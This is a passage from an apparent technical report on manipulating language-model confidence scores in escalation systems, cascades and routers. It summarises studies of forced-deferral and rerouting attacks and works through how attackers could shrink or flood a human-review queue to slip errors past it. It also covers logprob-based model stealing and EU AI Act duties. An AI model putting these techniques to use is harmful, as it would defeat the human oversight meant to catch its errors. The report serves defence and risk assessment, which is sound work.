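| Type of misleading document | Acknowledged the conflict | Acknowledged it when invited | Dangerous final answer | Dangerous final answer when invited |
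|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claims authority | 48% | 92% | 93% | 91% |
| Confuses the meaning | 38% | 92% | 95% | 83% |

Each figure comes from 108 cases, so the drop from 93% to 91% is two cases. A system that relies on such an agent needs separate software to stop the agent when it reports a conflict.

None of the four typical systems meets all the conditions for a confidence-guided attack. The riskiest system would make decisions about outsiders, let them try repeatedly and show them its confidence score. An example would be an online loan application that displayed its confidence in approval after every edit.

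### Scores that users never see

Many systems use a model's confidence score internally to decide whether to answer a query or pass it to a person or a larger model. An attacker may be able to raise or lower that score even if users never see it.

In *LLM Performance Predictors*, Bachar, Levi and colleagues (2026) built a content-moderation system of this kind. A language model labels each post, and a small statistical model estimates how likely the label is to be right. The statistical model uses the language model's token probabilities, its stated confidence, and whether it flagged the evidence or the policy as unclear. Posts with a low estimate go to a human reviewer.

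When GPT-4o mini labelled about 900 test items, the system sent 16% of them to a person, compared with 37% using the best single measure based on token probabilities. Costs rose by roughly 5% to 15% without the stated confidence, and usually by more without the token probabilities. An attacker who could shift only the stated confidence would therefore have limited influence over this system.

The savings are smaller than Bachar and colleagues report. They give a cost of $38 with GPT-4o mini, compared with $127 for trusting every label. But their formula counts the benefit of each caught error twice, first by removing the cost of the error and then by subtracting that cost as a saving. Counting it once gives about $120. That is still less than the best single measure, which would cost more than $200 on the same basis. The saving over trusting every label is small because they priced a review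 at 64% of the cost of an error, so a review pays only when a label has at least a 64% chance of being wrong.

Some agents decide when to involve a person without using a fixed threshold. *Act or Escalate?* (2026) found that models differed greatly in how readily they did so, and that neither size nor design predicted the differences. Combining extended reasoning with a prompt that spelled out the downsides brought the decisions close to the best possible. The tests covered only yes-or-no predictions, but they give operators good reason to measure this behaviour again whenever they switch models.

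### Forcing a query to the larger model

A cascade sends each query to a cheap model first and passes it to an expensive one if the cheap model's confidence seems low. Users have a reason to attack a cascade because they may want the better model's answer at the cheaper model's price.

In *Forced Deferral*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2026) attacked cascades that answer multiple-choice questions about images. They set the threshold so that a chosen share of ordinary queries, such as 10%, went to the larger model. They designed a coloured border that made the smaller model less certain but left the picture inside intact so that the larger model could still answer.

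The border worked on images that the researchers had not used to design it. On one dataset, it cut the average probability that a small Gemma model assigned to its chosen answer from 0.87 to 0.04. In most settings, close to 100% of queries then went to the larger model. In a Gemma cascade set to send 10% of queries to the larger model, the border raised accuracy on another dataset from 74.4% to 89.7%, so the attacker got better answers. That test had only 117 questions, but a rise of about 18 correct answers is unlikely to be due to chance.

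Suppose a query costs 1 unit on the smaller model and 10 units on the larger one. A cascade that passes 10% of queries to the larger model costs an average of 1 + 0.1 × 10 = 2 units per query. If it passes on every query, the average rises to 11 units, which is more than the 10 the operator would pay to use the larger model alone.

The attackers designed the border using the cheap model's logits, which are available to anyone if the model is free to download, so they did not need to see the cascade's confidence. The same border also lowered two other confidence measures, one based on the probability of the whole reply and one on how far five replies agreed, so switching between these measures would not have solved the problem. Liu and colleagues did not test verbal confidence. They suggest that an attacker could work from a related model, but their transfer tests changed the dataset or the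 larger model and kept the same cheap model. The border covers about 14% of the image, so it is easy to see.

*Rerouting LLM Routers* (Shafran, Schuster and colleagues, 2025) tested commercial routing services. A router chooses a model based only on the query, before any model answers, so it relies on a difficulty score instead of confidence in an answer. The researchers designed short token strings to attack four routers whose workings they knew, then added the strings to 72 queries sent to services they could not inspect.

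At Unify, the strings moved 79% to 91% of the queries that would have gone to the cheaper model to the more expensive one, and raised the total cost by about 1.7 times. At NotDiamond, they moved 15% to 21% in the main test. At OpenRouter, some strings sent every query to GPT-4o, which increased the cost more than eightfold, while others had no effect. In the researchers' experiments on their own routers, adding an instruction to treat the query as complex didn't work well. The commercial tests date from late 2024, so these services may have changed since.

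An attacker can also push queries towards the weaker model, to make answers worse or get around a stronger model's safeguards. *RerouteGuard* (2026) tested attacks that pushed routers towards the stronger model and towards the weaker one. *When Efficiency Backfires* (Sun, Chen and Li, 2026) did the same for cascades, using added text that targeted both the cheap model and the separate model that judged its answers. Across 33 configurations, the attacks cut accuracy by up to 84.6% and raised the token cost by up to 148.9%. An operator should not expect both of these worst cases at once.

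Sun and colleagues also note that an outsider may observe a system's response time or cost. Either can reveal which model answered, and therefore whether the hidden confidence was above the threshold. An operator could make all replies equally slow, but the cascade would lose its speed advantage. Shafran and colleagues suggest looking for users whose queries reach the expensive model unusually often, which doesn't require recognising the attack text.

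### What happens when the scores move

The damage depends on whether the attacker raises or lowers the model's confidence. Suppose a company's system labels 1,000 cases a day and sends those with a confidence below 80% to a person, who corrects every error in them. On a normal day, the person reviews 200 cases and corrects 60 wrong labels. The other 800 cases pass without review, and 40 of them have wrong labels.

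| Situation | Sent to a person | Errors caught | Errors missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 200 | 60 | 40 |
| Confidence lowered on 100 typical accepted cases | 300 | 65 | 35 |
| The same, but staff can review only 200 | 300 | 43 | 57 |
| Confidence raised on 50 typical uncertain cases | 150 | 45 | 55 |
| Confidence raised on 50 uncertain cases with wrong labels | 150 | 10 | 90 |
| 50 correct labels changed, confidence still high | 200 | 60 | 90 |

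Lowering the confidence increases the review workload by half. If the company has enough staff, accuracy improves slightly, because reviewers also see five errors that would otherwise have passed. If they can review only 200 of the 300 cases, chosen at random, and the rest go through unchecked, 17 more errors get through than on a normal day. An attacker who wants one particular case to go unchecked could use this to fill the queue with other cases, making a review of that one less likely.

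Raising the model's confidence is harder to notice than lowering it because the human review queue gets shorter, which a manager may welcome. An attacker who raises it only on their own wrongly labelled cases does far more damage than random changes would. In moderation, for example, a spammer needs to raise it only on spam that the model has labelled acceptable.

In the last row, the attacker turns correct labels into wrong ones without changing the model's confidence. Many answers changed this way in the tests described earlier. The company would see the usual 200 reviews and have no sign that missed errors had more than doubled.

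Checking a random sample of accepted cases would reveal errors that the queue misses. Normally 5% of accepted labels are wrong, but in the two worst rows of the table, about 11% are. If staff checked 100 accepted cases a day, they would find around 25 errors in five normal days and more than 50 in five days under attack. This takes extra work, but it doesn't depend on the model's stated confidence being reliable.

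An attacker can also target the 80% threshold. Lowering the model's confidence in a case from 82% to 79% has the same effect as lowering it to 20%, so an attack with a small average effect can still do a lot of harm if many cases lie just above the threshold. An operator can count those cases before deployment.

### Which providers return token probabilities

Providers have restricted access to token probabilities, partly because attackers can use them to copy part of a model. *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (Carlini et al., 2024) recovered the final layer of two older OpenAI models for less than $20. The attack combined token probabilities with logit bias, a setting that lets customers make chosen tokens more or less likely. OpenAI and Google changed their interfaces after the researchers reported the attack to them.

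OpenAI's API reference still lists both features, logit bias and probabilities for up to 20 tokens at each position, depending on the model. A user in the OpenAI forum thread *Logprobs deprecated for gpt-5 models?* says the restriction on reasoning models mentioned earlier dates back to o1-preview in 2024. The restriction also appears in OpenAI's guide to GPT-6 without a stated reason, so it may be unrelated to Carlini's attack.

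| Model and interface | Token probabilities |
|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol | No, because reasoning cannot be switched off |
| GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna | Only with reasoning off |
| Claude, through its OpenAI-compatible interface | No |
| Gemini, through its OpenAI-compatible interface | No, according to an undated forum reply |
| Gemini 2.0 and 2.5 Flash models | Yes, in Bachar and colleagues' experiments |

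The entry for Claude comes from Anthropic's *OpenAI SDK compatibility*, which says that the interface ignores requests for probabilities. The forum reply about Gemini answers Jiri_Podivin's question in *OpenAI API compatibility and logprobs*. Bachar and colleagues did get probabilities from Gemini models, so whether Google provides them may depend on the interface. Special services can expose more than ordinary chat does, as the Decisions API did with GPT-6 Luna's probabilities in the attack described earlier.

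With the strongest OpenAI models and Claude, an attacker has to ask the model how confident it is or estimate its confidence from repeated answers. OpenAI's API reference allows up to 128 answers per request, where the model supports it, so an attacker could get 20 answers with one request. The attacker would still pay for every answer, but a limit that counted only requests would miss most of the activity. Anthropic's OpenAI-compatible interface allows one answer per request.

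Operators also have less control over randomness than they used to. Claude models from version 4.7 onwards reject requests to lower it through that interface, and GPT-6 models don't accept the setting while reasoning is on. In these cases, an operator can't defeat self-consistency by lowering randomness.

### What European law requires

The EU's AI Act places its strictest requirements on high-risk systems. These include AI that screens job applicants, assesses people's creditworthiness or decides which emergency patients to treat first. They also include some AI in products that already need outside safety checks, such as some medical software. General chatbots and content moderation are not on the list of high-risk uses, although a company could build a high-risk system with the model behind a chatbot.

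Article 15 requires an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. The company that supplies the system must state in the instructions for use how accurate the system is and how the company measured that accuracy. The system must also resist outsiders who try to alter its use, outputs or performance. Where appropriate, this includes measures against adversarial examples, which the Act describes as "inputs designed to cause the AI model to make a mistake". The article sets no maximum attack success rate.

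Under Article 13, the organisation using the system must be able to interpret its output and use it appropriately. Article 14 requires human oversight, and the people responsible should be able to understand the system's limits and stay aware that they may trust it too much.

None of these articles requires a confidence score. A supplier could help users interpret an answer with a score or with other information, such as known error rates for different kinds of case. If the system produces a score, the duty to protect its outputs probably covers it, even if an attack changes only the score. No court can have settled this yet, because the high-risk requirements don't apply until 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment that came into force in July 2026, postponed these requirements from August 2026 and August 2027.
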